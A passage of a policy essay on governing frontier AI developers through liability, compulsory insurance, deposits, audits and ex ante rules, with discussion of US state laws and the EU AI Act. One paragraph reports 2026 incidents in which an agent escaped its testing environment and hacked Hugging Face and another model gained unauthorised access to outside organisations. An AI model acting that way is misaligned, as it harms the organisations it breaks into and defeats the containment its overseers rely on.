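Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar system for the developers of leading AI models. It would apply to events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have caused one. The developer alone would be liable, even if it had been careful, and would have to carry insurance. Trout would cap the developer's liability because premiums would otherwise be too high. Trout argues that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would probably lead developers to release fewer models without making each one safer.

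Trout argues for compulsory insurance partly because the developers who win the race may be the ones who most underestimate the danger. A distant risk of liability won't worry them much, but they can't ignore a bill from an insurer. Trout also expects insurers to join together, because none could carry such a large risk alone. With no competitors to undercut it, the joint insurer could pay for safety research and demand expensive safeguards.

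*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that a poorly designed insurance requirement could achieve very little. If the law required only about $100 million of cover for every kind of AI harm, insurers would compete to sell it cheaply and learn about the risk only as claims came in, while the largest developers would use captives. Trout would instead require a few major developers to buy a large amount of catastrophe cover from one specialised insurer, preferably one they owned together, and would not let a captive satisfy the requirement.

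Trout expects insurers to charge a yearly premium of more than 10% of the maximum payout to cover a risk this new, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. At 10%, $20 billion of cover would cost $2 billion a year. That is about 3% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its July 2026 rate, but it would keep most small developers out of the market.

Allen doubts that the nuclear system would transfer easily to AI. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors in known places under one regulator, and an accident causes damage mainly in one area. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. This objection applies more strongly to insuring every business that uses AI than to Trout's plan, which would cover only a few developers.

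However, if only five developers had to fund a pool the size of the nuclear one, each would owe more than $3 billion, compared with $166 million per reactor. They would also find it harder to supervise each other, because they compete for the same customers. American utilities have mostly served separate regions, so they could share safety information without helping a rival.

A single insurer might even prefer low safety standards. Courts often judge negligence by normal industry practice, so the insurer could pay out less by discouraging the industry from adopting stricter practices. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which industry practice does not affect whether a developer is liable.

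The American nuclear system has also never faced a catastrophe. Its worst accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $70 million, and reactor owners have never had to pay into the shared layer. Japan's government has estimated the total cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, including the clean-up, at well over $100 billion. An accident that expensive in the United States would use up the $16 billion and leave most of the loss with victims or taxpayers.

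An AI insurance scheme would also need a clear definition of the events it covers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident". The drug company Merck had a similar dispute with its insurers after the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017. They refused to pay about $1.4 billion because they considered the attack an act of war, and the case did not settle until January 2024.

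### The record of cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff base their doubts about AI insurance on the record of insurance against cyberattacks. They found that it did little to improve security, according to Allen's summary of their 2025 study. Insurers competed by offering lower prices and broader cover. They set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also reimbursed customers who paid ransoms to hackers, which arguably helped finance further attacks.

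Competition explains much of this. A company that dislikes its insurer's demands can switch to one that asks for less. If an insurer spends money making a customer safer, a rival can then win that customer by offering a lower premium.

Other writers see cyber insurance as a success. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' caution with making multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, standard. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published by the OECD's AI policy site, makes a similar case for insurers' long questionnaires and discounts for good security. Insurers may well have sped up these improvements, but companies also had their own reasons to make them as attacks became more common. It is also much easier to check whether a company uses multi-factor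 authentication than whether a new model would help someone build a biological weapon.

The AI insurance market now looks more like cyber insurance than nuclear insurance, with several companies competing to sell fairly small policies. Abraham and Sharkey expect it to grow as cyber insurance did and think fears that AI is uninsurable are exaggerated. Even if they are right about how much cover will be available, it may not make AI safer. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standardised reports of AI incidents because they don't expect insurers to collect good data on their own. Such reports would help insurers base premiums on policyholders' conduct, but would be of little use in assessing the risk of catastrophes that have never happened.

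### Catastrophe bonds and the state

Insurers can spread very large risks among investors by selling catastrophe bonds. Investors might put $1 billion into a trust for three years in return for a high rate of interest. If a specified disaster happens in that time, the insurer uses the money to pay claims. Otherwise the investors get it back. Pool Re, which insures British property against terrorism, raised £75 million this way in 2019.

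With a catastrophe bond, investors bear the loss, and their money is already in a trust when the disaster happens. If the insurer passes the interest on to a developer through the premium, the developer also pays for the risk in advance. However, the interest usually depends on how risky the developer looked when the bond was sold. A developer that relaxes its safeguards a month later may pay no more until the bond ends, and bond investors don't normally inspect developers. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely affect the stock market. An AI catastrophe could easily cause a crash, so investors would probably demand a higher return on a bond that covered one.

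Governments can cover losses that private markets won't. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, American insurers pay the first part of the losses from a major terrorist attack and 20% of the rest. Taxpayers cover the other 80%, up to a limit, and the government can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on insurance policies. The government charges insurers nothing in advance for this protection. A July 2026 report by AIUC, several insurance companies and researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and the research organisation RAND calls this a subsidy in practice, according to Allen. For AI, the report suggests about $500 million of private cover first, then an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars, and government money only above that. Developers as a group would then bear much more of the loss before taxpayers paid anything.

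An industry fund still needs a way to charge dangerous developers more. The US fund for oil spills is funded mainly by a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful company pays as much per barrel as a careless one. Trout considers this kind of insurance the worst for moral hazard, and reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

Trout proposes that the government charge developers a risk-based premium for disasters that no private insurer can cover. Taxpayers would bear the loss if a disaster happened, but the developer would have paid for the risk beforehand. For the release with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, the premium would be $1 billion, even if the developer could never pay for the catastrophe. The government could spend the money on safety. If the disaster were human extinction, nobody would be left to compensate, but the premium would still work as a tax on the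 risk.

The premium would be hard to set because it would depend on the same disputed estimates of risk as Weil's punitive damages. Developers would lobby for a low estimate, and officials who accepted it would be risking public money rather than their own. But even with a low premium, developers would be paying for a risk that the public now bears for free.

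## Which rules can act before the gain exists?

An insurance premium makes a developer pay for a risk in advance, but the developer can go ahead once it has bought cover. An ex ante rule can set a condition that a developer can't meet just by paying, such as passing a safety test.

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compares safety regulation with the threat of a lawsuit. He asks who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a suit, and what each system costs to run.

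### Shavell's four tests

Liability has an advantage over regulation when companies understand their own risks better than the state does. Shavell explains in a later survey that a regulator has to work out which precautions are worth taking, while a court applying strict liability only has to measure the harm. AI developers know far more about their models than officials do. But for an unlawful input, the main question is whether the developer had the right to use it, and an official can check a licence without understanding neural networks. For a dangerous capability, the developer's knowledge advantage is smaller than it looks, since developers don't fully understand the dangers either, and liability can discourage them from testing.

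The two kinds of violation differ more clearly in whether the developer can pay for the harm. Anthropic could not have paid $1.5 billion when it downloaded pirated books but could by the time it settled, whereas no developer could pay for a catastrophe.

Authors can sue as soon as they learn that someone has copied their books, but they may never find out. Shavell gives the example of people who don't know they are being harmed by a carcinogen they can't see or smell. An author whose novel has passed through two rounds of distillation is in a similar position. Nobody has a reason to sue over an unsafe release until it hurts someone.

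Liability is usually cheaper than regulation when harm is rare, because courts cost money only after harm has occurred, whereas a regulator has to check safe companies as well as dangerous ones. Catastrophes are very rare, but only a few companies build leading models, so checking them would cost little compared with even a small chance of disaster. Copying is common, and checking each dataset once before training might well cost less than arguing in court over millions of works afterwards.

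The case for regulating dangerous capabilities is therefore strong, mainly because developers can't pay for the worst harm and may face no suit for anything less. For unlawful data, the case depends more on how rich the developer is and how easily victims can trace their work. Lawmakers can use both regulation and liability. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, finds that this is generally best, because regulators make mistakes and some injurers escape liability or can't pay. Ramakrishnan reaches a similar conclusion about AI.

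### Before and during training

A rule about the origin of data can act first, before the developer trains on anything. Utsunomiya and colleagues, who favour such a rule, consider it unrealistic to find and remove every protected item in a modern dataset. A workable rule would probably have to apply to whole sources instead. The developer would record who supplied each collection, how it was obtained and on what terms.

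The terms matter because copyright is not the only limit. A dataset's licence may allow only non-commercial use. European law lets developers copy works for data mining if they have lawful access, unless the owner has opted out with a machine-readable notice. Utsunomiya and colleagues cite a 2024 Hamburg ruling, *Kneschke v. LAION*, as confirming that developers must obey such notices.

This kind of check would have been easy to apply to Anthropic in 2021, because the company had no receipt or licence for the books it took from LibGen. An inspector could have refused them without estimating what they would add to a model. Records are less useful when a supplier lies. If OkCupid had falsely assured Clarifai in writing that its users had agreed to share their photos, the paperwork would have looked complete. Good records about data also don't show whether the finished model will be dangerous.

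A government could also require permission for any training run above a certain size. Such runs need tens of thousands of specialised chips, so they are harder to hide than a skipped test. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). That presumption brings extra duties, but the developer doesn't need permission to start training.

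The size of a training run is a rough guide to danger. A developer that distils a leading model may get most of its abilities with far less computing, while a much larger run may produce a harmless model. Officials would also have to decide on a permit before anyone, including the developer, knew what the model could do. A permit would make more sense if it depended on things that exist before training, such as secure storage for the weights and a written plan for when to stop and test.

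Independent audits can begin at the same stage and continue for as long as the developer works on the model. An audit makes discovery of a violation more likely and usually faster, although it doesn't stop the violation by itself. Likelier and faster discovery improves two terms of the deterrence condition, the chance of a penalty (p) and the discount for delay (d). Kierans and colleagues point to aviation, where a standard requires software makers to document and trace their work throughout the software's life so that authorities can audit it. They argue that this has helped innovation by making companies less uncertain about their liability.

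An audit can also become a formality. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found formal compliance procedures existed alongside "strategic overlooking" of awkward safety problems in Japanese nuclear power before the Fukushima disaster. An auditor who only checks that an AI developer has filled in its own forms could miss similar problems.

### Why approval at release may come too late

A government could require developers to get approval before releasing an AI model, as drug companies must before selling a new medicine. But a developer can use an unreleased model immediately, whereas a drug company earns little from an unapproved medicine. Pistillo (2025) reports in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Pistillo also notes that developers can use their most capable models to design, train or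 improve the next ones.

Suppose the earlier $2 billion gain is held in weights whose remaining value halves every six months. If the developer uses the model internally for six months before applying for approval, and the regulator takes another six months to refuse, only $0.5 billion of the value is left. The developer hasn't collected all of the other $1.5 billion, because it couldn't sell access to the model. But the refusal doesn't remove whatever the model added to its successor.

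Harm can also occur before release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes two incidents from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Requiring approval at release would not have prevented the OpenAI agent's escape, because it happened during testing.

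A rule could therefore require tests before the developer's own staff use a model in their work. The tests would need a closed environment, since testing can itself be dangerous. Lawmakers would also have to define where testing ends. Otherwise a developer could let a model write the company's software for months and call that a test.

Rules on internal use are harder to enforce than rules on release. Kierans and colleagues warn that internal systems may remain invisible to outside regulators. Customers won't notice if a developer starts using a model internally too early. To detect a breach, officials would need inspectors, access to the developer's computer logs, or employees willing to report it.

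### What a deposit changes

Shavell, like Tan, suggests that a deposit may help when injurers can't pay. For AI, it could work as follows:

1. Before training, the developer puts money into a trust, where it earns 5% a year.
2. An independent auditor checks whether the developer has kept the rules.
3. The developer gets the money back with interest if it passes, and loses everything in the trust if it fails.

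Take the usual $2 billion violation and 15% discount rate, and suppose that an audit has an 80% chance of catching the violation within one year. This table gives the amount needed to deter the developer, assuming that it can pay:

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the money | Delay | Amount needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, ordinary enforcement | 30% | 4 years | $11.7 billion |
| Deposit, ordinary enforcement | 30% | 4 years | $9.6 billion |
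| Fine after an audit | 80% | 1 year | $2.9 billion |
| Deposit with an audit | 80% | 1 year | $2.7 billion |

Most of the improvement comes from the audit, which raises p and shortens the delay. The deposit improves d only a little, because law-abiding developers also pay it at the start, and a violator's extra loss comes only later, when the trust keeps the money. The interest offsets part of that delay.

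The deposit's main advantage is that the money will be available to pay the penalty. Suppose the developer has only $1 billion left when the auditor finishes. The expected loss from a $2.9 billion fine is then only about $0.7 billion, so the violation is profitable. Under the deposit, $2.7 billion has been in the trust since before training, so the penalty (F) is as large as the law intended. The deposit doesn't change the gain (G) or the part of it that a court can take back (R).

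Keeping $2.7 billion in the trust for a year costs even an honest developer roughly $240 million, because the deposit earns 5% while the developer discounts future money at 15%. A 5% chance that the auditor fails it by mistake adds about $125 million in expected cost. The requirement also shuts out developers that can't raise the deposit. Anthropic's first large funding round, at $124 million, would have covered less than a twentieth of it. A bank or insurer could guarantee the deposit for a fee, and would then have its own reason to examine the developer.

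Even a deposit with a good audit may not stop a developer that expects to go bankrupt if it doesn't launch first. In the earlier example, such a developer gained $20 billion from the violation, so the deposit would have to be about $27 billion.

### What the law requires now

The main laws on leading AI models in the United States and Europe don't require developers to get permission before training, using or releasing a model. The American laws mostly require developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risks, follow those plans, and report to the public or the state.

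| Law | Takes effect | Duties about internal use | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | Assess and manage catastrophic risks | No audit required |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 2027 | Review risk assessments when deciding on extensive use | No audit required |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Send the state regular summaries of risk assessments | Yearly independent audit |
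| AI Act (EU), general-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Disputed | The Commission can evaluate a model |

The state laws place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York originally defined these developers by computing power but switched to revenue to match California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York's final law requires a developer's safety plan to cover the decision to release a model or "use it extensively internally" (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*). The plan must also cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft.

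Illinois passed a broadly similar law in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new model. If the developer publishes on the day of release, outsiders have no time to object, but a developer with no summary to publish can't lawfully release the model. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

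Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois requires them starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay leaves time to build the necessary expertise. The duty to publish a safety plan also begins in 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

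The auditors must have relevant expertise and no financial conflict of interest, and the developer must publish a redacted version of their report (Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must give them all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. These powers are useful, but the auditors check whether the developer followed its own plan, so a developer with a weak plan could pass. A pending bill in the New York State Senate would require regulators to set minimum standards for such plans by July 2028.

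The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 without postponing enforcement against general-purpose models. The amendment delays the rules for "high-risk" systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Rules for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, now start in December 2027, and rules for AI in products such as medical devices start in August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models had applied for a year when the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026.

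Developers of general-purpose AI models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the material they trained on, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. The summary helps copyright owners find out whom to sue, but it isn't a check before training. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Some of the requests were about copyright and focused on companies that had not published a summary, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

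The Commission also has a much stronger power. It may request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93*). After the summer's incidents, a Commission spokesman said it could do so "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Although Article 93 provides for a request, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

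A European recall would end a developer's European sales of the model, but it wouldn't remove the weights from a computer in California or undo their contribution to a successor. The Commission can also close a case by accepting a developer's promise to add safeguards and making that promise binding. This may protect the public from then on, but the developer keeps what it has already gained.

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers internal use. The Act does not apply to "research, testing or development activity" before a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service (article quoted in Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment EU AI Act*). Pistillo argues that a company puts a system into service when its own staff start using it, unless the company built it solely for scientific research. But the Act's definition of putting into service refers to "own use in the Union", so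 a system used only in California might fall outside the law until someone in Europe uses its output.

The two summer incidents may settle part of this question. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that hacked outside organisations. Constantin writes that the AI Office sent the companies formal requests after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing.

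A voluntary code that accompanies the Act goes further. Its signatories commit to "only proceed with the development" or use of a model if its systemic risks are acceptable (quoted in Pistillo). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code and Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The commitment is close to a rule for stopping before the gain exists, but the developer makes the first judgment about which risks are acceptable.

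### Objections to acting early

Regulators may set bad rules because they know less about AI models than the companies that develop them. Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team. But many useful checks don't require a developer's knowledge of its models. Shavell observes that an inspector can easily see whether a factory's smokestack is tall enough. An inspector can similarly see whether a developer ran a required test or holds a licence for a dataset. Deciding which test would reveal a dangerous capability is much harder. Officials depend on the developers and outside experts for that, and a rule written in 2026 may require the wrong test by 2028.

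Courts don't avoid this problem by applying negligence, because a jury also has to decide which precautions were reasonable. The jury knows what went wrong, but it decides only after the harm has occurred.

Prior approval also delays the benefits of useful models, and most reviews will presumably find nothing that justifies the wait. How much a developer loses depends partly on whether its rivals must wait too. In the earlier race example, launching second instead of first cost a developer $2 billion. A review that takes equally long for everyone leaves their order unchanged, so each developer loses less than it would by waiting alone. The public still gets the models later, but a regulator could shorten that delay by reviewing test results during training and keeping full reviews for models with substantially new abilities.

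Regulation may protect large companies from competition, because they can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones can. The state laws address this by exempting developers with less than $500 million in revenue from the heaviest duties. The exemption helps competition, but it also frees a start-up with little revenue and a dangerous model from the Illinois audit, and liability deters that kind of developer least. A threshold based on what a model can do would match the danger better, but applying it would require testing the model.

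Developers can't escape rules about release simply by moving their headquarters abroad. Crowell & Moring notes that the state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois. The European Commission explains that the AI Act likewise applies to companies that sell models in the EU, wherever they are based. To avoid the rules, a company would have to give up those customers, which few leading developers would do willingly.

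Developers can more easily avoid rules about training and internal use by moving abroad. A developer could train a model in a country with no permit system, use it there to build a successor, and apply for American or European approval only for the successor. Regulators could refuse approval unless the developer proved that it had built the earlier models under equivalent rules. To check this, they would depend on foreign records or on the other country agreeing to let inspectors in.

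### Rules still need a penalty

A developer can ignore an ex ante rule, like any other law. New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and charges them $1,000 for each day they fail to file (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). In July 2026, Anthropic was earning $1,000 every half second. Companies may still file because they dislike openly breaking the law, but the charge gives them almost no further reason to.

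*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2026 would create an AI Safety Board and penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A daily penalty helps because it grows while the developer delays. But a developer that broke one requirement for four years would owe at most $365 million, compared with the $11.7 billion needed in the worked example.

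Shavell notes that governments may have to enforce regulation with criminal penalties when a company can't pay. Prison threatens even the managers of a bankrupt company, who can't insure against it or pass it on to shareholders. Prison is easier to justify for knowingly starting a forbidden training run than for misjudging a model's risks.

Unlike these penalties, a stop order can reduce G itself. If officials stop a training run before it produces a useful model, the developer has spent money and gained almost nothing. Suppose instead that they stop a developer after it has received $0.2 billion of an expected $2 billion. With the usual odds and delay, a fine of about $1.2 billion would outweigh the $0.2 billion. If the developer knew the order would come at that point, it would not expect to receive the remaining $1.8 billion.

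The order has this effect only if it comes early and someone other than the developer can carry it out. A cloud company can cut off computing power for a training run, and European businesses can stop buying a model that the Commission has withdrawn. No outside party can stop internal use in this way, though employees may report it. Illinois requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report problems inside the company, and the AI Office runs its own channel for whistleblowers. If nobody reports a developer that secretly keeps using a forbidden model, the developer keeps the same gain as it would if it left a fine unpaid.
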